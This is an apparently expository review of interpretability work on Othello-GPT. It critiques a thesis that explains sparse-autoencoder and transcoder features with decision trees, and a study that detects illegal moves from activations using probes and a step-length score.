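Zhang limited the trees to a depth of ten. For each feature, Zhang kept the shallowest tree with an F1 score of at least 0.99, or the highest-scoring tree if none reached that. Zhang excluded features with fewer than three positive or fewer than three negative examples.

These are the results for the transcoders:

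| Layer | Live features | Analysed | F1 above 0.99 | F1 above 0.90 | Distinct rules | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 543 | 258 | 58.1% | 84.9% | 243 | 13.6 |
| 1 | 820 | 444 | 16.7% | 75.7% | 438 | 10.3 |
| 2 | 1,075 | 647 | 10.4% | 67.5% | 617 | 16.8 |
| 3 | 1,422 | 896 | 4.9% | 48.7% | 845 | 19.2 |
| 4 | 896 | 542 | 4.1% | 57.6% | 515 | 29.9 |
| 5 | 3,151 | 2,938 | 1.8% | 70.8% | 2,907 | 227.9 |

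And for the SAEs:

| Layer | Live features | Analysed | F1 above 0.99 | F1 above 0.90 | Distinct rules | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 627 | 617 | 35.8% | 50.2% | 312 | 29.7 |
| 1 | 948 | 714 | 28.2% | 61.1% | 517 | 45.4 |
| 2 | 922 | 663 | 20.7% | 63.8% | 574 | 37.4 |
| 3 | 532 | 351 | 15.4% | 63.5% | 310 | 24.0 |
| 4 | 730 | 460 | 10.2% | 59.1% | 361 | 22.9 |
| 5 | 5,156 | 4,108 | 6.8% | 43.3% | 3,452 | 256.1 |

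The decline is steady only at some thresholds. The transcoders get worse with every layer at 0.99 and at 0.95, where their share falls from 84% to 24%, but at 0.90 the last transcoder does better than the two before it. The SAEs decline steadily only at 0.99. At 0.90, they improve from layer 0 to layer 2 before getting worse. The last SAE has 280 features above 0.99, more than any other dictionary, but its share is low because it has so many other features.

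### Mostly empty squares, then deep trees

Zhang numbers the squares from 0 to 35, row by row. These are some of the features in the thesis:

| Layer | Feature | Rule | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Transcoder 2307 | Nobody has played on 22 or 27 | 1.000 |
| 0 | Transcoder 2871 | The latest move was 32 | 1.000 |
| 1 | Transcoder 1700 | At least 28 discs on the board and fewer than three legal moves | 0.959 |
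| 2 | Transcoder 4349 | All four corners and three whole edges are full | 0.993 |
| 3 | SAE 771 | Nobody has played on 27 | 1.000 |
| 4 | Transcoder 3534 | The disc on 8 is theirs | 0.959 |

"Nobody has played on 27" means that square 27 is empty. All four SAE features that Zhang presents as case studies concern whether squares are empty, including one for a pair of squares. Because empty squares are easy to read from a move list, a high score in an early layer may reflect how easy the fact is to detect more than how well the dictionary works.

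Feature 4349 is active only at the very end of the game, yet the dictionary contains 29 duplicates of it. Zhang suggests that training devotes more of the dictionary to more salient features.

By layer 4, simple features are rare. Feature 3534 needs one question, but 74% of the layer's interpretable features need between five and ten. Zhang writes that most of the uninterpretable features appear to compute the directions and positions of flips, but gives no count or example. Zhang presents no case studies from layer 5 and acknowledges that most of its trees with F1 above 0.90 are too deep and complex for people to understand.

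### A tree that scores 0.99 on a balanced sample

Before fitting the trees, Zhang sampled equal numbers of positions where each feature is active and where it is inactive. In real games, the average feature is active on only 1% to 7% of positions, depending on the dictionary (L0 divided by the number of live features).

This matters because F1 depends on how common the positive cases are, as a formula in *Steering LLMs?* (2026) makes explicit. If there are *r* negatives for every positive,

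$$F_1 = \frac{2\,\text{TPR}}{2\,\text{TPR} + r \cdot \text{FPR} + \text{FNR}}$$

where TPR is the tree's recall, FNR is the share of active cases that it misses, and FPR is the share of inactive cases that it wrongly marks as active. Take a tree that catches 99% of active cases and raises a false alarm on 1% of inactive ones:

| Feature is active on | Negatives per positive | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of positions | 1 | 0.99 |
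| 5% of positions | 19 | 0.91 |
| 1% of positions | 99 | 0.66 |

In the last row, half of the tree's positive predictions are wrong. *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) warns of the same effect, in which precision and F-scores look too good when the test set is more balanced than the real data.

Whether this inflates the thesis's scores depends on how the validation set was sampled, which Zhang doesn't explain. It was probably held out from the balanced sample. A tree with no false positives would keep its score on real games, so the score for "the latest move was 32" is probably accurate. The scores of deep trees that did only moderately well could fall the most.

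Some of the samples are also very small. The five layer 4 features that Zhang inspected individually had between 30 and 1,000 positive examples. The tree for the feature with 30 has a perfect score, but if a fifth of the sample was held out, that score is based on only about six positives. The same validation scores also determined which tree depth to keep, which favours trees that scored well by chance.

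### The vocabulary has no "this square is legal"

The last layers of Othello-GPT have to work out which squares are legal. One would therefore expect late features to be about legality, as He and colleagues found in their last MLP layer and Wong found for the corner A1. But the list of facts contains no entry for whether a particular square is legal. It has only the number of legal moves and some summary of where they are. The facts about lines concern the square just played, so they don't help to identify a line that the *next* move could flip. (The list of derived facts begins with "such as", so it may not be complete, but nothing else in the thesis suggests that such an entry exists.)

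A single feature that perfectly encoded "this corner is legal" would then look complicated. A tree could describe it with one question if the vocabulary included that fact, but otherwise it has to rebuild the rule from individual discs, as an OR over 12 line patterns. Suppose the corner is empty and the opponent's discs fill all three lines that reach it. The move is illegal, but to confirm this from single squares, a tree has to check that four squares on each line are not "mine", which takes 12 questions when the limit is ten. Such boards are rare, so a deep tree could still do fairly well without handling them. That would fit layer 5, where Zhang describes most of the features with F1 above 0.90 as "moderate fits from a deep, complex tree".

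A detector for one short line pattern should be easier for a tree to fit. "Corner empty, next square theirs, the one after it mine" takes only three of the available questions. If layer 5 consisted of clean detectors for short patterns, the trees should have fit many of them closely. Only 53 features in the last transcoder score above 0.99, and Zhang doesn't list their rules. The low share is mild evidence against clean detectors for short patterns in this dictionary, but not against compact legality features or features that cover several patterns in one direction.

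To test whether the trees were too weak, Zhang compared each one with a *random forest*, which combines the votes of 100 trees. Both methods used the same facts and depth limit.

| Which method has F1 above 0.90? | Transcoder features | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 70.9% | 70.3% |
| Only the forest | 13.3% | 7.7% |
| Neither | 13.1% | 20.0% |

The few remaining features did better with a single tree. Zhang concludes that the main bottleneck is the set of facts rather than the classifier, and that 13.1% of transcoder features and 20.0% of SAE features lack adequate descriptors. This is sensible, but it undermines the claim that late features are inherently complex. If the vocabulary is missing a concept, a low score doesn't show whether the concept is simple. Legality features could also be in the second row, because a forest is better at approximating an OR over many patterns.

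The comparison is also inconsistent with the main results. In its first row, at least 70.3% of SAE features have a single tree with F1 above 0.90, but the counts behind the earlier table give 49.8%. Zhang doesn't explain the difference, so small gaps between layers or dictionaries shouldn't carry much weight.

The remark about flips in layer 4 is puzzling for a related reason. Flipped squares and flip directions are in the vocabulary, so a tree would need only one question for "the latest move flipped 14" or "the latest move flipped discs upwards". Perhaps these features concern the flips that the next move would cause. Such a feature would be a line pattern or a group of them, one layer before the end. This is a guess, but it is easy to check by adding the 32 legality facts and the 316 line patterns to the vocabulary and refitting the trees. If late scores jump, the features were simple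 but the original vocabulary lacked the terms to describe them simply.

### 256 active features where a few would do

The number of active features is a second reason to doubt that the last layer is inherently complex. On average, 256 features of the last SAE are active at once, though the vector they describe has only 128 numbers.

The model uses that vector only to produce the scores for the next move. Apart from a rescaling, each score is a weighted sum of the vector's 128 numbers, and the scores already separate legal from illegal squares almost perfectly. An SAE could therefore have one feature per square that is active when the square's score is high. It would need 32 features, only a few of them active at a time, and should lose little accuracy. Training didn't find this sparse solution, although it seems to exist.

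The sparsity penalty may be the cause. Zhang left λ at 1 for every layer, and reports that changing it has almost no effect because the optimiser rescales the gradients that set the thresholds. Training therefore determined each dictionary's sparsity. Zhang calls the resulting levels the layers' "natural levels", but without a working way to control sparsity, one can't tell whether a sparser dictionary would have had simpler features.

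Many of the features are dispensable. When Zhang removed the least active of the last transcoder's 3,151 features, the remaining 800 were enough for 99.58% accuracy. Only two of those 800 have F1 above 0.99.

The missing reconstruction term also raises doubt about whether these features belong to the network or to the SAE. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained SAEs on GPT-2 Small with a similar loss, which compares only the network's final outputs with and without the SAE. For about the same drop in performance, these SAEs needed 27.5 active features where ordinary ones needed 69.4. But the activations in later layers moved much further from their original values, so the network may have computed the same answer in a different way. Two SAEs trained this way from different random starting points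 also learned quite different features, whereas ordinary SAEs learned similar ones.

Braun and colleagues largely fixed both problems by adding a penalty for changing the activations in later layers. Karvonen's *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) also describes end-to-end training as combining output matching and reconstruction. Zhang uses neither safeguard and reports no test with a second random seed.

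The thesis's loss is in one respect even looser than that of Braun and colleagues, which trains the SAE to reproduce the network's own output, including its mistakes. Zhang's loss rewards correct predictions of the next move in the game, so a dictionary could lower it by determining which moves are legal more accurately than the network does. A transcoder with 8,192 features in place of 512 neurons has ample capacity to do this. High accuracy shows that the features are sufficient for predicting moves, but not that the network computes with them.

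### Does 2,907 rules mean fragmentation?

The last transcoder has 2,907 distinct rules for 2,938 features, on a board with 32 playable squares. That is too many rules to be strong support for many narrow detectors. The whole board has only 316 line patterns, so one feature for every pattern would account for only about a tenth of the rules.

The count measures how often two fitted trees are identical. There are enormously many possible trees with up to ten levels of questions from a list of 700. If two features both represent "this corner is legal" and the vocabulary can't express it, each gets an approximate tree fitted to its own random sample, and the two trees will almost certainly differ in some detail. Duplicates are easy to spot only when the rule is simple, as in the layer 0 SAE, where 617 features share 312 rules.

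A better test would group the last transcoder's features by the square whose score they change most, since these features write directly into the vector that determines the scores. The group for one corner would show fragmentation by line only if its features were active for different lines, rather than all being active whenever the corner is legal.

### Six interventions in one game

To check that the features affect the network's predictions, Zhang changed selected ones and looked at the effect on the next move. All six experiments use the same 32-move game:

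| Dictionary | Change | Squares | Probability before | After | With control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcoder, layer 0 | Swap "latest move was 32" and "latest move was 18" | 17 (legal only after 18) | 0.05% | 14.1% | – |
| | | 23, 31 (legal only after 32) | 12.7% | 0.2% | – |
| Transcoder, layer 4 | Switch off nine features related to "8 is theirs" | 6 (should become legal) | 0.02% | 7.37% | 0.02% |
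| | | 2, 3 (should become illegal) | 25.68% | 21.84% | 26.01% |
| Transcoder, layer 0 | Switch off "19 is empty" after move 3 | 19 | 40.5% | 21.4% | – |
| Transcoder, layer 1 | Switch off a feature with a complex rule | All legal squares | 75.1% | 91.4% | – |
| SAE, layer 2 | Switch off "16 is empty" | 16 (after move 8) | 9.53% | 0.02% | – |
| SAE, layer 4 | Switch off ten features related to "20 is theirs" | 2, 10, 23, 32 (should become legal) | 19.98% | 34.06% | 20.37% |

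If the game is replayed with Black playing 18 instead of 32 on move 15, White has seven legal moves, so an ideal network would give square 17 a probability of 1/7, or 14.3%. Swapping the two features produced 14.1%, so for this square the network responded almost exactly as it should have if Black had played 18.

The layer 4 transcoder result is more mixed. After move 8, Black has nine legal moves. Squares 2 and 3 are legal because a move on either would flip the white disc on square 8, down the column from 2 and along a diagonal from 3. If that disc were black, both moves would be illegal, and square 6 would become legal because a move there would flip the disc on square 7. Black would then have eight legal moves, each with an ideal probability of 12.5%. Square 6's probability got more than halfway to 12.5%, but squares 2 and 3 kept 85% of their probability when it should have fallen to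 zero.

Two things could explain this. Earlier layers have already written "8 is theirs" into the residual stream, and the intervention doesn't remove it. Switching off "theirs" also isn't the same as writing "mine", which a move on 6 requires. Switching off only three of the nine features lowered the probability of squares 2 and 3 more than switching off all nine did, to 17.48%, so the features evidently don't all change that probability in the same direction. The same intervention in layers 2 and 3 had almost no effect, which Zhang attributes to redundant features or to later layers compensating for the change.

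The two "empty" experiments worked as expected, since an occupied square can't be legal. In the SAE version, the probability of square 16 fell by more than 90% at all 14 points in the game where it was legal.

In the layer 1 experiment, White has two legal moves after move 3, squares 9 and 19. Before the intervention, the network gave nearly 20% probability to square 7, where White had already placed a disc, and only 75.1% to the two legal squares together. Top-k accuracy can't detect this kind of error because it is perfect whenever the two legal moves rank first. Zhang doesn't say whether the original network makes the same mistake or the transcoder introduced it. Either way, nearly unchanged top-k accuracy is weaker evidence that the dictionary is faithful than it seems.

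The final experiment has a similar oddity, because the four squares that are supposed to be illegal had a combined probability of 20% before any change.

Only two of the six experiments report a control. In the layer 4 transcoder experiment, the main test switched off nine features but the control switched off only one unrelated feature, so it doesn't show what removing nine arbitrary features would do. Zhang presents the experiments as case studies and lists the use of a single game as a limitation. None of the experiments involves a legality feature, a feature for a flipped disc alone or anything in layer 5, so they can't help determine what the late features mean.

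### Is it impossible to trace circuits here?

Zhang did not trace how earlier features cause later ones, and calls complete tracing "currently impossible" because circuit tracing requires interpretable features at every depth and under 2% of the last transcoder's features are interpretable.

The method Zhang has in mind comes from *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025). It replaces parts of a language model with transcoders and draws a graph of how their features affect each other on a given input. The *circuit-tracer* package on PyPI calculates the direct effect of every active feature on every other one, and adds "error nodes" for whatever the transcoders fail to capture. The graph can be drawn without labels, which matter only for reading it, and then only for the features on the path of interest. Wong could follow the legality of A1 through a small number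 of features without labelling the rest.

A threshold of 0.99 is also a strict definition of "interpretable". Tracing might help with labelling, because a feature with a messy tree would be much easier to understand if its main causes were "8 is theirs" and "14 is mine".

Other obstacles, which Zhang doesn't discuss, are more serious. With over 200 active features in the last layer, any graph would be crowded. Each transcoder also learned to work alone in an otherwise intact network. Zhang reports no accuracy for all six inserted together, and nothing in the training aligned one transcoder's output directions with the directions the next one reads. A path through several layers could therefore describe a chain of transcoders that never operate together.

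### Local rules and the Othello world model

Zhang thinks the decline across layers fits the "bag of heuristics" account well, with local rules in the early layers and multi-step reasoning that is hard to decompose in the later ones. But Lin and colleagues found their strongest evidence in later layers, where they matched individual neurons to line patterns. Singh and colleagues' trees also fitted raw neurons best in layers 5 and 6 of an eight-layer network, the opposite of Zhang's trend. If the last layer really has hardly any simple rules, that would count against the "bag of heuristics" account.

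Zhang argues that superposition limited the trees fitted to raw neurons, which reached an R² of about 0.8, and that sparse features remove this limit because their trees reach F1 scores above 0.99. These scores aren't comparable, since R² measures how well a tree predicts the strength of an activation, whereas F1 here measures only how well it predicts whether the feature is on or off. Zhang also used deeper trees, more facts and a smaller board. Singh and colleagues attribute the limits of their method to long conditions, continuous quantities and computations spread over several neurons or heads.

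The thesis cites Yuan and Søgaard (2025), *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, as a second source for the view that Othello-GPT relies mainly on local heuristics instead of a coherent model of the board. That description is wrong, because Yuan and Søgaard argue that networks trained on Othello moves do learn a model of the board, and they don't propose local heuristics. They describe their evidence as considerably stronger than that of earlier work.

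Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models, including GPT-2, T5 and LLaMA-2, to predict Othello moves. When trained on all of the synthetic games, every model predicted an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time. Error rates rose to roughly 3% to 6% when the models had to predict two moves in a row. Yuan and Søgaard then looked for a linear map that turns one model's internal vectors into another's. After this alignment, the vectors for synthetic games had cosine similarities of between 73% and 97%, depending on the pair of models and the method. They take this as a sign that different models learn similar features of the board.

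That evidence is less direct than it sounds. The aligned models had each been trained on only 20,000 games, and between 24% and 38% of their predictions for synthetic games were illegal. Models that make so many mistakes can't represent the board reliably, so their similarity must partly reflect something simpler, such as which moves have occurred and how far the game has progressed.

The study doesn't address how a network computes legality either. A network could represent the board accurately and still use hundreds of separate line detectors to read legal moves from it, so it can have both a world model and a bag of heuristics. Without Yuan and Søgaard's study, the thesis's only support for local heuristics is Lin and colleagues' report and its own decision trees, which lack the information needed to recognise a legal move.

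## Detecting illegal moves from feature activations

A feature for "C5 is legal" is active before anyone plays C5. Cao and colleagues ask whether the network's activations after an illegal move show that the move broke a rule.

Othello-GPT has no obvious reason to represent whether a move already played was legal, because Li and colleagues trained it only on legal games.

The network itself makes illegal moves more often than its 0.01% error rate suggests, because that rate counts only its top prediction. Cao and colleagues had it generate 1,000 games by sampling each move from its predicted probabilities, and 115 of the games contained an illegal move, a rate of about 0.2% per move. The network gives illegal squares a small probability at each move, and the chance of picking one adds up over 58 moves.

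### Three kinds of illegal move

Cao and colleagues sort illegal moves into three classes. The examples here are for White in the worked position, where only C5 and E3 are legal:

| Class | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Occupied square | The square already holds a disc | C4 |
| No flanked disc | The square is empty, but the move would flip nothing | D2 |
| Wrong player's turn | The square is empty, and the move would flip discs only for the other player | E6 |

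E6 would be legal for Black, because the white disc on E5 lies between it and the black disc on E4, but White can't flip anything from there. A wrong-turn move never flanks a disc for the player to move, so it is a special case of the "no flanked disc" class. The move list doesn't record colours, so a player moving out of turn looks the same as one choosing a square that is legal only for the opponent.

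Moves to occupied squares should be the easiest illegal moves to detect, since the same square appears twice in the move list. Detecting a move that flanks no discs requires checking lines of discs. Singh and colleagues found neurons that do this for possible next moves.

### Probes for a move already played

The study uses Li and colleagues' eight-layer network and examines the residual stream after layer 5 (counting from 0). To train the legality probes, the group took positions from 800 games and replaced the move played with an illegal one from each class, so the versions differ only in the last move. The probes take the activations at that move as input.

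A linear probe that separates legal from illegal moves has an accuracy of 89% and an AUROC of 0.94 on held-out games. A second probe, which also classifies the kind of violation, has an accuracy of 78%, compared with 25% for guessing. Surprisingly, it does worst on occupied squares, with an F1 score of 0.64.

Part of this success could come from cues that have little to do with the board state. A corner move is nearly always illegal early in the game, for example, so the square and the move number alone partly predict legality. A probe given only those two inputs would show how well they predict it.

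The "legal" direction from the four-way probe and the "illegal" direction from the two-way probe are nearly opposite, with a cosine of −0.83. Two random directions in this space typically have a cosine of about 0.035 in absolute value, so the two probes found roughly the same axis. Any good pair of probes should find opposite directions, because a move is illegal exactly when it isn't legal, so this result is not evidence of separate "legal" and "illegal" features.

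The two-way probe also uses one direction for all 60 squares. Features for legal next moves need a different direction for each square, but a single direction can be enough here because only one move has just been played. That direction could still reflect the combined activity of many local detectors.

### A flip that differs by one move

Cao and colleagues also tested whether the network applies the flanking rule to legal moves. They collected 1,000 cases in which a move flips exactly one disc. For each, they found another legal move in the same position that doesn't place or flip a disc on any line through the flipped disc. The two games differ by one move, and the disc changes colour in only one.

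From the perspective of the player who moves next, the flipped disc should be labelled "theirs" and the unflipped disc "mine". A board probe's logit for "mine" minus its logit for "theirs" differs between the two games by 14 on average. If the values were −7 in one game and 7 in the other, the probability of "mine" rather than "theirs" would be 0.1% and 99.9% respectively.

This is cleaner evidence that the network tracks flips than high accuracy over whole boards, where most squares are easy. But the measurement is of the disc's colour, so it doesn't show whether the network has a separate feature for "this disc has just flipped". It also covers only single-disc flips from the middle of the game.

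### The step-length score

The probes need labelled examples of illegal moves. Cao and colleagues wanted a detector that didn't need them, so they borrowed an idea from research on detecting AI-generated videos. In *AI-Generated Video Detection via Perceptual Straightening*, Internò, Geirhos and colleagues (2025) pass the frames of a video through an image network. They measure how far the network's internal vector moves from one frame to the next and how sharply its path turns. A classifier trained on these measurements separates real from generated videos with an AUROC of 0.986.

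In Othello, the steps are moves instead of frames. Let $z_t$ be the activation vector at move *t*. The length of the step that leads to it, and the comparison with legal games, are

$$d_t = \lVert z_t - z_{t-1} \rVert_2, \qquad g_t = \frac{\mu_t - d_t}{\sigma_t}$$

where $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the average and standard deviation of the step length at the same point in 1,222 legal games. If the usual step at move 20 were 20 with a standard deviation of 2, a step of 17 would have a *g* of 1.5. A positive value means that the step was shorter than usual.

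The final score compares *g* over the four steps before a suspect move with *g* over the four steps starting at that move. It is high if the activations were changing normally and then began to change unusually little from one step to the next.

The score therefore needs the three moves after the suspect one, so it can't flag an illegal move as it happens. The probes don't have this limitation because they use only the activations at the move itself.

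It isn't clear why an illegal move shortens the steps. With "mine" and "theirs" as labels, every disc that doesn't flip changes its label from one turn to the next, while a flipped disc stays "theirs". If the network simply represented an illegal move as flipping nothing, its board representation should change more than usual, so the short steps must have another cause. Perhaps the network doesn't write some of the information that normally follows a capture, or represents the new board more weakly.

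### How well the score works

For the main test, the group made two altered versions of each of 500 games by replacing one move between moves 10 and 34. One version has an illegal move there, and the other has a different legal move. Both then continue with the original game's remaining moves, which were played from a different board position.

Comparing against a substituted legal move is sensible, because otherwise the score might only reflect that the rest of the game no longer fits. When the group compared two legal substitutes with each other, the AUROC was close to 0.5, as it should be. Still, neither version is a normal game, because the source games eventually fill every square, so even the version with a legal substitute plays the substitute's square again later.

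| Moves compared with legal substitutes | Where the score measures steps | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| All illegal moves | Raw activations | 0.68 |
| No flanked disc | Raw activations | 0.76 |
| Occupied square | Raw activations | 0.60 |
| All illegal moves | Features of the best SAE | About 0.75 |

An AUROC of 0.68 is clearly better than chance but too low for a practical detector. At the cut-off that Cao and colleagues chose, the score flags 66% of illegal moves but also 32% of legal ones. If one of the 50 moves it can score in a full game were illegal, it would flag about 16 legal moves, and only about 4% of flagged moves would be illegal.

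The gap between 0.68 and the probe's 0.94, which come from different test games, suggests that most of the relevant information is in the direction of the activations rather than in how far they move. Step length was still the best of the simple measures. The turning angle, which was the stronger signal in Internò and colleagues' videos, never exceeded 0.569 in Othello, on either raw activations or SAE features.

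Moves onto occupied squares are again the hardest class to detect. The network may compute flips from the square just played and the discs around it without checking that the square was empty, since that check would be redundant in legal games. A move onto an occupied square could then appear to capture a line, and the activations would look normal, whereas a move that flanks no discs would produce no flips. Sorting the occupied-square moves by whether they would capture a line if the square were empty could test this explanation.

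The disturbance also seems short-lived. In another experiment, the group let the network choose the moves that followed the changed one. More than eight moves later, games with an illegal substitute were no further from the original game than games with a legal one, to within 0.5%.

### Eight kinds of dictionary

Cao and colleagues then measured the steps between lists of feature activations instead of between raw vectors. They compared eight types of SAE, each with 8,192 features. Karvonen and colleagues had released five of them, including the gated and p-annealed types from their board-game benchmark, and Cao and colleagues trained the other three.

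*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect different results from different types of SAE. It argues that every SAE is built on assumptions about how a network arranges its concepts, so changing the type can reveal some concepts and hide others. A feature in a standard SAE is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it could fail to detect legality reliably, as with the four C5 boards, unless the network has already combined the information from the separate lines.

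Hindupur and colleagues designed a type of SAE called SpaDE for concepts without flat boundaries. Its features respond to how close a vector is to learned prototypes. SpaDE was among the eight types tested, but the gated SAE gave the best result, about 0.75.

The improvement over raw activations is probably too large to be due to chance alone, although choosing the best of eight on the same 500 games slightly inflates the best result. The improvement appears only for some types, so converting activations to sparse features doesn't automatically make rule violations easier to detect.

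It is harder to say what the gated SAE does better. At their default settings, the eight types had between 33 and 1,808 features active at once, so the group chose versions with similar sparsity, between 184 and 260 active features. But these versions differ greatly in how well they recover the board, with reconstruction F1 scores from 0.46 to 0.94. Karvonen and colleagues also trained theirs on raw activations, while Cao and colleagues rescaled the activations first. Any of these differences, rather than the type of SAE, could explain a difference in detection.

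According to the appendix, the benchmark's code divides Othello coverage by 192 properties but scores only the 128 that concern discs, so coverage can't exceed 0.667. Cao and colleagues kept this calculation to make their results comparable with earlier ones. If Karvonen and colleagues' best coverage of 0.52 was also divided by 192, correcting the divisor raises the average F1 of the best single features for disc positions to 0.78, which is much closer to one feature per fact. But the correction may not apply, because the published coverage of 0.99 for linear probes is above 0.667 and can't have been calculated this way.

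### From a better score to particular features

The gated SAE's result doesn't identify a legality feature. The step length combines changes in all 8,192 features into one number:

$$d_t^2 = \sum_i \left(f_i(x_t) - f_i(x_{t-1})\right)^2$$

The improvement could come from a few features that respond to illegal moves, or from small changes in hundreds of features for discs, flips and the stage of the game. Cao and colleagues make no causal claim, so the network might not use the difference that the score detects to predict the next move.

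Each feature's term in the sum is its exact share of the squared step, so comparing these shares between the illegal and legal versions of the same game could help identify the features responsible. If the difference came mostly from features tied to particular squares and directions, it would suggest that the score detects the absence of ordinary flip computations. If the same few features accounted for the difference wherever the illegal move was played, they would be candidates for a general representation of rule-breaking. One could then test whether the network uses them by switching them off and checking whether its predictions after an illegal move change.
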